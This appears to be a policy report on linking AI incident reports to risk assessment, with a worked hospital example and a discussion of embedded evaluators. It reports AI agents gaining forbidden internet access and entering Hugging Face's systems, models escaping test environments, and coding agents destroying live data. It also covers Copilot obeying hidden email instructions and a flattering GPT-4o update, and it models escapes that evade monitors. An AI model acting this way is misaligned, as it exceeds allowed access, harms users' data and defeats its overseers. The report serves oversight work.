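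It is unclear how many of these changes resulted from the incident, because at about the same time OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company saying the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". A week later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described its stronger safeguards as a response to both the incident and Astra. The incident probably influenced at least some of the changes, since OpenAI paused some work immediately after it and extended monitoring to the kind of evaluation in which it occurred.

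OpenAI also found that staff had not passed on early warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' behaviour was, and allowed the evaluations to resume after repairs. As at Cork University Hospital, the information did not reach the people who could have acted on it. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who must respond and who can stop a run.

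OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors, so this estimate gives little idea of how well they would detect a different kind of incident.

In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI promised to take its review to its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group. Its two August posts do not include what those bodies decided or a new rating for the risk that a model escapes control, though the company may have revised that rating internally. OpenAI also planned to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets its risk thresholds, so the incident may eventually affect the thresholds as well.

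Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework provides less evidence about incidents. The company attributed the revision to experience with earlier versions and developments in safety practice. It named no incident, though that experience could have included incidents it did not disclose.

### How METR checked Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report. It examined in most detail the risk that AI could greatly speed up AI research. From mid-August to late October, METR's researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff. They also read a private version of the report.

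METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

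Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to KSL. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say exactly how much.

An earlier review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, also challenged Anthropic's reasoning. It found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR wrote an updated review to reflect planned changes, which METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make in the public report.

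Readers can check only part of METR's work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. McCandlish acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

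None of this is an audit of how Anthropic uses incident reports. METR had extensive access when it studied the pace of research, which is not mainly a question about incidents, but much less when it reviewed the misalignment section, where incidents matter more. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing.

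An auditor could test the link by tracing a random sample of the company's evaluation incidents forward from the log, as in a hospital audit. They could also search the evaluation records for incidents missing from the log, much as Anthropic searched its 140,000 runs.

### Do developers document the risks that later cause harm?

Rao and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the risks developers describe with recorded incidents. They analysed nearly 460,000 model cards, the public descriptions developers attach to models on Hugging Face, and extracted about 3,000 distinct risks. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias, but paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in the AI Incident Database.

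This suggests that many developers assess how a model might fail but neglect how people might misuse it. However, a model card is only a public summary, and a large company may keep a much fuller risk assessment private, so developers may have considered risks that their model cards leave out.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 publicly reported incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Most resulted from how people used the system rather than from a technical fault, and most harmed someone other than the user. For example, a fraudster may use the software to imitate the voice of someone who has never used it. A developer that collects complaints only from customers would probably not hear from that person.

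These figures do not show how often each harm occurs. The incidents came from databases that rely heavily on news coverage, which can miss harm that builds up slowly. Li and colleagues also assumed the worst outcome when they could not tell whether an incident had caused harm. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong. This is a reasonable way to identify dangers, but it mixes potential harm with actual harm.

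A company's own monitoring records should be more complete than news reports, but they also have gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that counted only automated alerts would have left out more than a third of the known incidents.

Public databases contain even less information about what companies did after an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found a formal public response to only 48 (5%). Responses were no more likely when the developer or deployer was identifiable. Companies may have fixed the problems behind some of the other 914 incidents without announcing it, but other developers cannot learn from the database which controls failed or whether the fixes worked.

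## Building the link between incidents and risk assessment for AI systems

Reporting laws leave the organisations that build and use AI systems to decide much of how incidents feed into risk assessments. This invented example shows how a hospital and a developer could connect the two. The hospital uses an AI tool that records consultations, looks up the patient's medicines and drafts 40,000 clinical notes a month. A doctor or nurse corrects each draft and signs it. In one month, staff report 12 signed notes with a serious omission, such as an allergy the patient had mentioned.

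### From 12 reports to about 800 omissions

Twelve reports in 40,000 notes suggest that the tool is very reliable. To check, the patient safety team picks 400 signed notes at random and compares each with the recording of the consultation. Eight of them (2%) have a serious omission. If the other notes are similar, the monthly total is

40,000 × 0.02 = 800,

and the capture rate is 12/800, or 1.5%.

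The team found only eight omissions, so the 95% confidence interval for the 2% omission rate is wide, from about 0.9% to 3.9%. That range implies between 360 and 1,560 omissions a month, which means staff reported between 0.8% and 3.3% of them.

The interval allows for chance but not for mistakes by the reviewers, who may disagree about which omissions are serious. A second clinician should therefore review some of the notes without seeing the first reviewer's answers. The reviewers also need the recordings, because a note with a missing allergy can look complete. If the hospital deletes each recording as soon as someone signs the note, nobody can compare the two.

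### What changes in the hospital's risk register

The old register entry relied on staff reports. It also assumed that one serious omission in 2,000 leads to serious harm:

12 × 12 / 2,000 = 0.07 a year, or one in 14 years.

With 800 omissions a month, the estimate is

800 × 12 / 2,000 = 4.8 a year.

The confidence interval is 2.2 to 9.4 a year. This hospital defines "likely" as two to ten times a year, so the likelihood score rises from 2 to 4 for any rate in the interval. With a consequence score of 4, the risk score doubles from 8 to 16.

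The assumption of one in 2,000 is the weakest part of the calculation. Staff may report the most alarming omissions and ignore safer ones, in which case the average omission is less dangerous than the reports suggest. The hospital can test the assumption by searching patients' records for harm that followed an omission. If the true rate were 4.8 cases a year, the chance of a year with no cases would be less than 1%. If a thorough search of a year's records found none, the hospital would therefore have good reason to lower the estimate.

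The register also lists the clinician's review as an "effective" control. The safety team looks at the original drafts of the same 400 notes and finds serious omissions in 20, of which clinicians corrected 12. The review therefore catches about 60% of omissions, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. The team changes the control's rating to "partial" and records the figures behind it.

The software could display the allergies in the patient's existing record next to the draft and ask the clinician to confirm them. This would be better than an email asking clinicians to read more carefully, which would be a weak response, but it would not help with an allergy the patient mentioned for the first time. Until the developer finds the cause, the board has to decide whether to accept the risk or switch the tool off in the clinics where omissions are most dangerous.

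### What the developer learns from the hospital

The hospital knows what clinicians corrected and what happened to patients, but it can't see how the tool produced a draft. The developer can, but may never hear what happened to the patients. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single organisation can see every sign of harm from an AI system. They reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that only six explicitly described channels for reporting problems, though the others may describe such channels elsewhere.

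In the invented case, the hospital sends the developer the 12 reports and the 20 faulty drafts. The developer runs the 20 consultations through the tool again. Fourteen were unusually long, and a program that shortens long transcripts had cut off their last few minutes before the model wrote the notes. Patients had mentioned allergies and new symptoms in those minutes, as they were about to leave.

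In its risk assessment, the developer assumed that 5% of drafts have a serious omission and that clinicians catch 95% of them. That would leave omissions in 0.25% of signed notes, but the hospital found eight times as many. The developer has to correct this assumption for every customer. If 50 hospitals of this size use the tool, they may together have about 40,000 omissions a month, while each receives only a dozen reports.

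A worn pump usually fails at one plant at a time, but a software update can introduce the same fault at all 50 hospitals on the same day. When one hospital reports a fault, the developer should therefore warn the others without waiting for a fix. The reporting laws in Europe and California would not require the developer to report omissions that harmed nobody, so the hospitals' contracts should require these warnings.

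The developer can run the same recordings through the old and new versions of the program and compare the drafts. The hospital should still check a new random sample, because the change may have caused different omissions. Another 400 notes would be too few to detect a modest improvement. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, the hospital would need about 2,300 notes from before the change and 2,300 after.

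### What to log so that investigators can find the cause

The tool in this example is a simple AI agent, because it looks up information by itself. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the causes of such incidents into three kinds, which often combine. This table applies them to the invented case:

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Possible cause of a missing allergy | Evidence needed |
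|---|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training, the developer's standing instructions, and the software around the model | A program cut the end of the transcript | What went into and came out of each component; a log of changes |
| Contextual factor | The task, the tools and the available information | The medicines database did not respond | The request to the database and any error message |
| Cognitive error | The agent overlooks or misunderstands something, makes a poor decision or carries it out badly | The model received the full transcript but left the allergy out | The model's full input, its written reasoning and the draft |

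The term "cognitive error" describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. The model's written reasoning can help explain an error, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

Every incident report should include the exact version of the model and system, the settings that are safe to share, and the tools the agent could use. Activity logs often contain personal information, so the report should include only a redacted version. The developer and deployer should keep the complete logs for investigators, along with records of what changed in each new version.

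The change records matter because developers often replace models. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues report that even OpenAI was unsure of the cause, but suspected that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial. An investigator would have needed a list of those changes to know where to start.

Without logs, outsiders may be unable to determine why an AI system failed, as happened with a security flaw called EchoLeak. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal confidential information. From the public evidence, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. These faults may need different fixes, so although Microsoft has since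 fixed the flaw, outsiders would need the logs to judge whether the fix addresses the cause.

Logs are useful only if they still exist when someone notices the problem. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers had agreements under which it normally kept nothing. If a doctor discovers a missing allergy at the patient's next appointment three months later, a 30-day log is gone. The hospital could keep its own logs until most patients have had their next appointment, and keep logs of a confirmed incident until the investigation ends.

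### Why monitoring software misses bad output

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which Sidhu and colleagues cite, examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. The monitors for generative AI also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%).

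One reason is that 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview. Another is that Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of services. Such a monitor can detect that a system is slow or has stopped responding, but the hospital's tool can deliver a well-written note on time and still omit an allergy. Chen and colleagues call this kind of failure "invalid inference" and found that users often reported it.

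The 38.3% is a share of recorded incidents, so it excludes those that neither a person nor a monitor noticed. It is also several years old and comes from one company. Among the serious incidents studied in depth, only 14.5% involved bad output, and most of the others involved slow services or failed deployments. The hospital therefore can't use the figure to estimate how many omissions a monitor would catch, but the figure is a good reason to make reporting easy, for example with a button next to each draft.

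The same research reveals a gap in Ezell and colleagues' framework, which they acknowledge is incomplete. Their main system factors do not include hardware, but infrastructure problems caused 27.2% of the serious incidents at Microsoft, and a faulty processor can make a model produce gibberish. Investigators should also log which machine handled each request.

A quick fix can also leave the cause in place. Software bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes changed the code. Engineers often rolled back to an earlier version or used a temporary workaround instead. Restoring service first makes sense, but the developer should keep the incident open until someone has dealt with the cause.

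### Auditing the hospital and the developer

The hospital's auditors can check all 12 reports instead of taking a sample. For each one, they look for the register entry, the decision about the rating and the message to the developer. They also ask for the figures behind the claim that clinicians catch 60% of omissions, and ask whether anyone repeated the check after the last software update.

The developer receives about 600 such reports a month from its 50 customers, so its auditors need a random sample. They trace each sampled report to the developer's risk assessment. They also pick an assumption from the assessment, such as how many errors clinicians catch, and search all customers' reports for evidence against it.

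Neither audit on its own would find a report that got lost between the two organisations. Auditors who look for the hospital's 12 reports in the developer's log might find only nine, because the hospital sent the other three to a sales manager who apologised but did not log them. Sidhu and colleagues propose giving each initial report a number that later reports repeat, and the hospital and developer could share such a number. The contract also needs to let the hospital see the result of an independent audit of the developer, since the hospital's own auditors usually have no right to inspect a supplier's records.

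Both sets of auditors should also check that the random reviews of notes continue, because the 12 reports cover only 1.5% of the estimated omissions.

### Which methods carry over to AI

| Method | Does it carry over? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring by potential harm | Yes | A specific possible accident, and a list of the controls that remained |
| Two-way audit sampling | Yes | Access to the records of both developer and deployer |
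| Updating a rate | Yes, for frequent faults | Less weight for data from older versions |
| Precursor models | Partly | Measurements of how often each control fails |
| Resident inspectors | Partly | Legal powers, and access to incident records and staff |

Scoring by potential harm works for the note-drafting tool because the possible accident is clear. Suppose a note omits a penicillin allergy, but a pharmacist finds it in an older record before the patient receives the drug. The patient is unharmed but could have died, and the scorer can list which checks remained after the pharmacist's. For a general-purpose model, a scorer could imagine almost any disaster, so the score should depend on a specific and plausible one. The fixed weights in the European aviation scheme should not be reused for AI systems, because nobody has shown that they suit AI controls.

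The score should also reflect how many people a fault can reach. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether one fault in many deployments is one incident or many. A developer can avoid that problem by recording both numbers, here one fault and about 40,000 affected notes a month. The fault should count as one event when estimating how often new faults appear.

Rate updating needs an adjustment because the system itself changes. Suppose the hospital checks 400 notes from the new version and finds two omissions. Combining them equally with the eight from the old version gives 10/800, or 1.25%. Ignoring the old version gives 0.5%. If the analyst decides that the old data deserve a quarter of their original weight, the estimate is

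(2 + 2) / (100 + 400) = 0.8%.

The weight of one quarter is a judgement, and the analyst should explain it. The old data should get nearly full weight if the developer has changed only the screen layout, but may warrant almost none if it has replaced the model.

Precursor models depend on knowing how well controls work. For the note-drafting tool, the hospital has measured the first two steps, faulty drafts and clinicians' corrections, and can improve its estimate of the third, harm to patients. There is much less evidence for catastrophic risks. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents leading AI companies have disclosed caused neither widespread deaths nor more than $1 billion in damage. If there has been no such catastrophe in about four years of widespread use, the 95% upper limit on a constant rate is about 0.75 a year. This limit rules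 out very little, and newer AI models may be more dangerous than those used during that period.

There have been smaller events that could serve as precursors. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* mentions models that escaped test environments and coding agents that ran destructive commands on live data. An analyst could draw an event tree for an escape, but the probabilities would be very uncertain. Suppose isolation fails in 1% to 20% of attempts, and the monitor misses 5% to 50% of the escapes that follow. The chance that an attempt succeeds unnoticed is then between

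0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

The higher figure is 200 times the lower one. Even this range could be wrong, because a model that can defeat the isolation may also be better at evading the monitor. The tree can still show which control to test next. Developers can measure some of these probabilities by staging escape attempts and counting how many the monitor catches, though a real attempt may differ from a staged one.

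### What is easier with AI

A developer can replay a case many times to see whether an AI system makes the same mistake again, whereas a hospital can't make a nurse repeat a night shift. According to Ezell and colleagues, a replay may require the same model version, settings and surrounding software. Outside tools also matter because a medicines database, for example, may have changed since the incident.

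Replay can also miss a fault, because many AI models give different answers to the same input. If an omission occurs in 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 50 replays will all look correct (0.98^50). The developer would need 149 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the omission at least once.

Logs can also be far more complete than hospital incident reports, because software can record every draft whether or not anyone notices a problem. The developer could use another AI model to check all two million notes its 50 customers produce each month against the recordings. If 2% of notes have omissions, and the checking model catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of good notes, it will flag 36,000 notes with omissions and 19,600 good ones. People would still need to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged notes.

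The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, saying that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or "missing key details".

### Government evaluators inside AI companies

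The AI proposal closest to the NRC's system of resident inspectors is the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from three members of the US Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Two rival bills would rely on independent organisations instead. This table compares the proposal with nuclear inspection and with the outside assessors OpenAI accepted in November 2026:

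| | Resident nuclear inspectors | SAFE AI Act (draft) | OpenAI's outside assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The regulator | The government | Four outside research organisations |
| Main task | Inspect the plant and how it handles problems | Test models | Assess models, training and safeguards |
| Source of access | Law | Law | Agreements with OpenAI |
| Can the government stop unsafe operation? | Yes | Yes, it could block a model's release | No such power under the agreements |
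| In force? | Yes | No; most measures would start after 18 months | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act would also require companies to report incidents and would set civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Checking whether a company learned from an incident is different from testing a model, because evaluators would need to read the incident log, follow reports to the risk assessment and question staff.

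Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a further reason for this kind of access. Apollo argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as the model. Apollo is one of OpenAI's assessors and so has an interest in such work, but the incident supports its argument, because a test of the finished model would not have shown that early warnings had failed to reach OpenAI's leaders.

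Companies have begun to admit evaluators voluntarily. In September 2026, several signed an accord with President Trump that included internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

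The companies still control much of what evaluators can see. At OpenAI, Apollo's assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one critic said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. The terms in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

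Limited access can still produce useful findings. In a pilot in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. According to Soni and Mehraj, in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. A resident inspector could check the fixes the following month.

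The evaluators' independence is a further difficulty. Anthropic promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's and named the consultancy Accenture as the first. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Government employees would avoid that conflict but would need rules against moving straight into jobs at the companies they had inspected.

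Anthropic has also given access to six researchers from METR. A security consultant, Jacob Krell, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and compared the group with the larger teams of examiners at big banks. But the NRC intends to keep as few as two resident inspectors at a nuclear plant. Two can be enough partly because they have a detailed procedure, a risk model of the plant and specialist teams to call on. Evaluators at AI companies have little of this yet, so they probably need more people.

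*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues against relying on government testing because the necessary tests do not exist yet. It prefers licensed private verifiers, who would compete to develop them. The lack of tests is a serious problem for anyone who has to certify that a model is safe. It matters less for incident records, because an evaluator needs no new tests to see that a report of an escaped model never reached the risk assessment.

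The small number of companies also makes government evaluators more practical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, and suggests that government assessment could be faster than building a private industry from scratch, and more independent. It also warns that requiring an assessment of every new model depends on the agency having enough staff. Thousands of hospitals and other deployers would still need ordinary auditors, since no government could place an evaluator in each one.

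### Objections to building the link

If each of the 400 sampled notes takes ten minutes to check, the monthly review takes about 67 hours of clinicians' time, or six seconds for each of the 40,000 notes. If the tool saves clinicians one minute per note, the review uses a tenth of the time saved. A small clinic with 500 notes a month could not justify a sample that large, but several clinics using the same tool could share one.

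The privacy objection is harder to answer, because the recording that reveals an omission also contains everything else the patient said. Sidhu and colleagues caution that attackers can sometimes identify people even after an organisation has removed their names. The hospital can reduce the risk by keeping recordings on its own systems, restricting who can open them and deleting most after a fixed period. It can send the developer only the parts needed to find the cause. Some patients will still refuse to be recorded, and the hospital should write their notes without the tool.

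Lawyers may advise the hospital not to write down that it has about 800 serious omissions a month, because an injured patient could use the document in court. Ezell and colleagues find that uncertainty about liability discourages organisations from recording and sharing information about AI incidents. Lawmakers could protect analyses that hospitals and developers exchange for safety purposes, as US law already protects those that hospitals send to patient safety organisations. Courts should still be able to see the patient's own records. Without such protection, the hospital takes on some legal risk by measuring omissions, but the omissions endanger patients whether or not it measures them.

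Numbers such as "1.5%" can also look more exact than they are. The hospital should give the board the sample's range of 0.8% to 3.3% and explain that the chance of harm from each omission is an assumption. The board can still act, because the risk is "likely" throughout that range. For a catastrophic risk with a 200-fold range, a single probability would mislead the board. The developer should instead state which controls it has tested, what the tests found and what evidence would make it stop using the model.
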